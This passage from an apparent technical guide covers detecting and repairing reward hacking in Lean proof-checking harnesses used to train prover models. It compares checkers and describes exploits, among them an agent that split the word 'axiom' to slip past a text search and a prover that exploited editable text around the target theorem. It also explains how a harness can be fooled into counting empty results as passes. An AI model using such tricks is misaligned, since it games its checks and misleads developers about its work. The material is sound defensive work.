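| Text of the proofs | No common feature | The same tactic or construction appears in unrelated theorems |

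Steering can also overload the pool, which makes old proofs fail too, but the recent ones still reach their limits on the idle machine. Longer honest proofs can look like steering in that experiment. Rerunning the checks with a much larger limit helps to tell them apart, since many honest proofs will then pass. If the harness never rewards unfinished checks, steering is unlikely, and a rise in unfinished checks is more likely to come from longer proofs or a busy pool.

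None of these charts would show a fault that leaves a complete and convincing reply, so the harness should also recheck a sample of accepted proofs in a new process. If a share $f$ of accepted proofs are false, a sample of $k$ contains at least one false proof with probability $1-(1-f)^k$. With 27 rechecks per step and $f$ at 1%, the probability is 24% over one step and 93% over ten. Sampling more heavily from problems with a single accepted attempt would find most faults sooner, because a lone pass has the largest effect on the model.

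A language model can help pick out suspicious proofs. In May 2025, GasStationManager asked OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both now old models, to judge two of DeepSeek's proofs without access to Lean. Both recognized the false proof and pointed to `apply?`, but they also rejected the valid one, which Lean needs a lot of memory to check. That mistake matters because proofs with heavy automation are the most likely to cause unfinished checks. A model's verdict can justify running a strict check but can't replace it.

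### Choosing a checker for accepted proofs

Four tools can recheck a Lean proof more strictly than a search for error messages, but they don't all check the same thing. The times come from Xin and colleagues' comparison on 1,000 requests, with a limit of 600 seconds each.

| Tool | Compares the statement | Restricts axioms | Reruns the kernel | Median time | Verdicts within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
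| AXLE's strict check | Yes | Yes | No | 0.97 s | 100% |
| SafeVerify | Yes | Yes | On the submitted file | 10.1 s | 99.9% |
| comparator | Yes | Yes | On the whole exported environment | 95.7 s | 93.8% |
| leanchecker | No | No | On the compiled file | – | – |

The tool leanchecker, formerly lean4checker, has been part of Lean since version 4.28.0. Xin and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it doesn't check a file against a requested statement.

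AXLE's check catches some determined cheating even though it doesn't replay the proof. Xin and colleagues describe a coding agent that built the word "axiom" from two pieces, so that a text search would miss it, and used the resulting axiom to prove the theorem. The file compiled, but AXLE's check rejects the pattern because it inspects the axioms themselves. However, the check accepts a proof of `False` that a program inserted into the environment with kernel checking turned off, while a replay rejects that proof.

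SafeVerify works on compiled files and reruns the kernel on the submission but not on its imports. Mario Carneiro pointed out in Rute's discussion thread that someone who controls an imported file could hide anything in it. This isn't a problem for a prover that submits a single file and imports only Mathlib.

A harness that reads SafeVerify's output can also count missing results as successful proofs. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, its JSON output marks a successful declaration by setting `failureMode` to null. A harness that tests `record.get("failureMode") is None` would therefore also accept an empty record, and an `all(...)` over the list of declarations would accept an empty list. The harness should require exit status 0, look up the theorem by name, and only then read the field.

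Comparator gives the strongest guarantee of the four. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, it builds the reference file and the submission in a sandbox, exports both, and compares the statements and everything they refer to. It then checks the axioms and replays the submission in Lean's kernel, and optionally in a second, independently written kernel. One listed assumption is that the user has not compiled the submission before, because a hostile file could have changed the reference. The training pool has already compiled every candidate, so the recheck should run on a different machine.

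AXLE and comparator agreed on all 938 requests for which both returned a verdict. Comparator timed out on the other 62, so agreement over all 1,000 requests is between 93.8% and 100%. The SafeVerify results imply that AXLE accepted 58 or 59 requests in total, and comparator confirmed 58 of them. AXLE therefore accepted at most one of the 62 requests that timed out, so at most one of them can be a false pass. For the rest, the only possible disagreement is that AXLE rejected a valid proof.

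Most of the agreement is on rejections. Comparator rejected none of the 58 accepted proofs it could check, but by the $3/n$ rule the true share it would reject could still be as high as about 5%. SafeVerify and AXLE disagreed on seven proofs, all of which SafeVerify wrongly rejected. Lean includes the file's module name in the internal names of private helper lemmas, so SafeVerify failed to match the same helpers in two differently named files.

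Whether a tool fits inside a training loop depends on its throughput. On the same machine, with four requests at a time, AXLE completed about 1,550 requests per hour, SafeVerify 385 and comparator 94. At comparator's rate, one machine could recheck about 27 proofs during a training step of 1,050 seconds. Rute suggested reserving full replays for final results and for nightly or weekly tests. He argued that if the slower check contradicts the faster one, the developers have found either a bug or an exploit.

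### Repairing a run after a fault

Once the developers find a fault, they have to work out which stored proofs it affected. If the log shows how each check ended, they can begin with the passes that lack a completed check. Otherwise they have to recheck every pass since the fault entered the harness. A run of 100 steps with 600 passes per step would leave 60,000 proofs to recheck. At the speeds above, this would take one machine about 39 hours with AXLE and almost four weeks with comparator. As suggested earlier, they could reserve comparator for a sample and for any proof they intend to publish.

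The recheck should use the original version of Lean and generous limits, or valid proofs will fail for unrelated reasons. If the recheck also times out, the result is still inconclusive. The developers should keep that proof out of the training data, but they shouldn't count it as a false proof.

The developers need to remove false proofs from the next round of supervised training because a model can learn an exploit by imitation. They should also look for less direct effects, such as unsolved problems disappearing from training. *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, for example, describes a pipeline that drops a problem once every attempt at it has passed in at least two consecutive rounds. If a model could reliably trigger false passes, a pipeline like this could drop problems the model hadn't solved, and the developers would have to put them back.

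The next decision is where to resume training. A jump in the pass rate comes late, because a trigger has to become fairly common before it moves the average. It is safer to sample proofs from several saved checkpoints on a fixed set of problems and score them with both the old rule and the repaired one. The gap between the two scores measures how much the model relies on the fault. The latest checkpoint with a gap no larger than the starting model's is a good place to resume. If the gap only grows over time, a binary search through 100 checkpoints needs about seven comparisons.

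The best-documented repair is that of LongCat-Flash-Prover, whose loophole was the editable text around the target theorem, not a crash or a timeout. Before resuming from step 80, the developers added a parser to the reward that compares the structure of the whole submission with that of the original problem. They then applied three successively stricter checks to proofs of the same 1,024 problems from each model:

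| Requirement | Exploiting model, step 100 | Repaired model, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| The surrounding text also passes the new check | 286 | 499 |

Under the old reward (the second row), the exploiting model appeared to solve almost every problem, but the new check rejected 713 of its 999 passes. After 16 steps with the repaired reward, the other model had far more proofs that met all three requirements, so the repair worked. But 203 of its 702 passes under the old rule still failed the new check. Some of these failures may come from habits the model had already acquired by step 80, which would be a reason to use an earlier checkpoint. Others may be valid proofs that the parser rejected because they contain a forbidden construct. The counts alone don't show how many failures had each cause.

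A developer whose harness counted unfinished checks as passes could follow the same steps, but instead of the parser would use a rule that requires positive evidence. Comparing the old and new scores would then show how many passes came from missing results.

Developers should also correct published scores and report the inconclusive cases. On a benchmark with several attempts per problem, a problem is inconclusive if no attempt proved it and at least one check did not finish. Suppose a recheck of 244 problems finds 200 proved, 30 with every attempt rejected, and 14 inconclusive. The corrected score is 82.0%, and longer checks could raise it to at most 87.7%. The developers should publish the time and memory limits with these figures, since a reader with a larger machine may settle some of the 14.

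Other people can confirm a correction only if they have the proofs. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu rechecked 635 published miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from another prover, Kimina-Prover-72B. None contained `sorry`. Eleven of Kimina's proofs used `native_decide`, a tactic that trusts Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and all the others passed the paper's strictest axiom check. The DeepSeek set has one proof fewer than the original release, which would fit the removal of the proof with `apply?`. *ProofGate* could not audit Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F results, because the files released as its proofs contained only the benchmark's statements with `sorry` in place of each proof.
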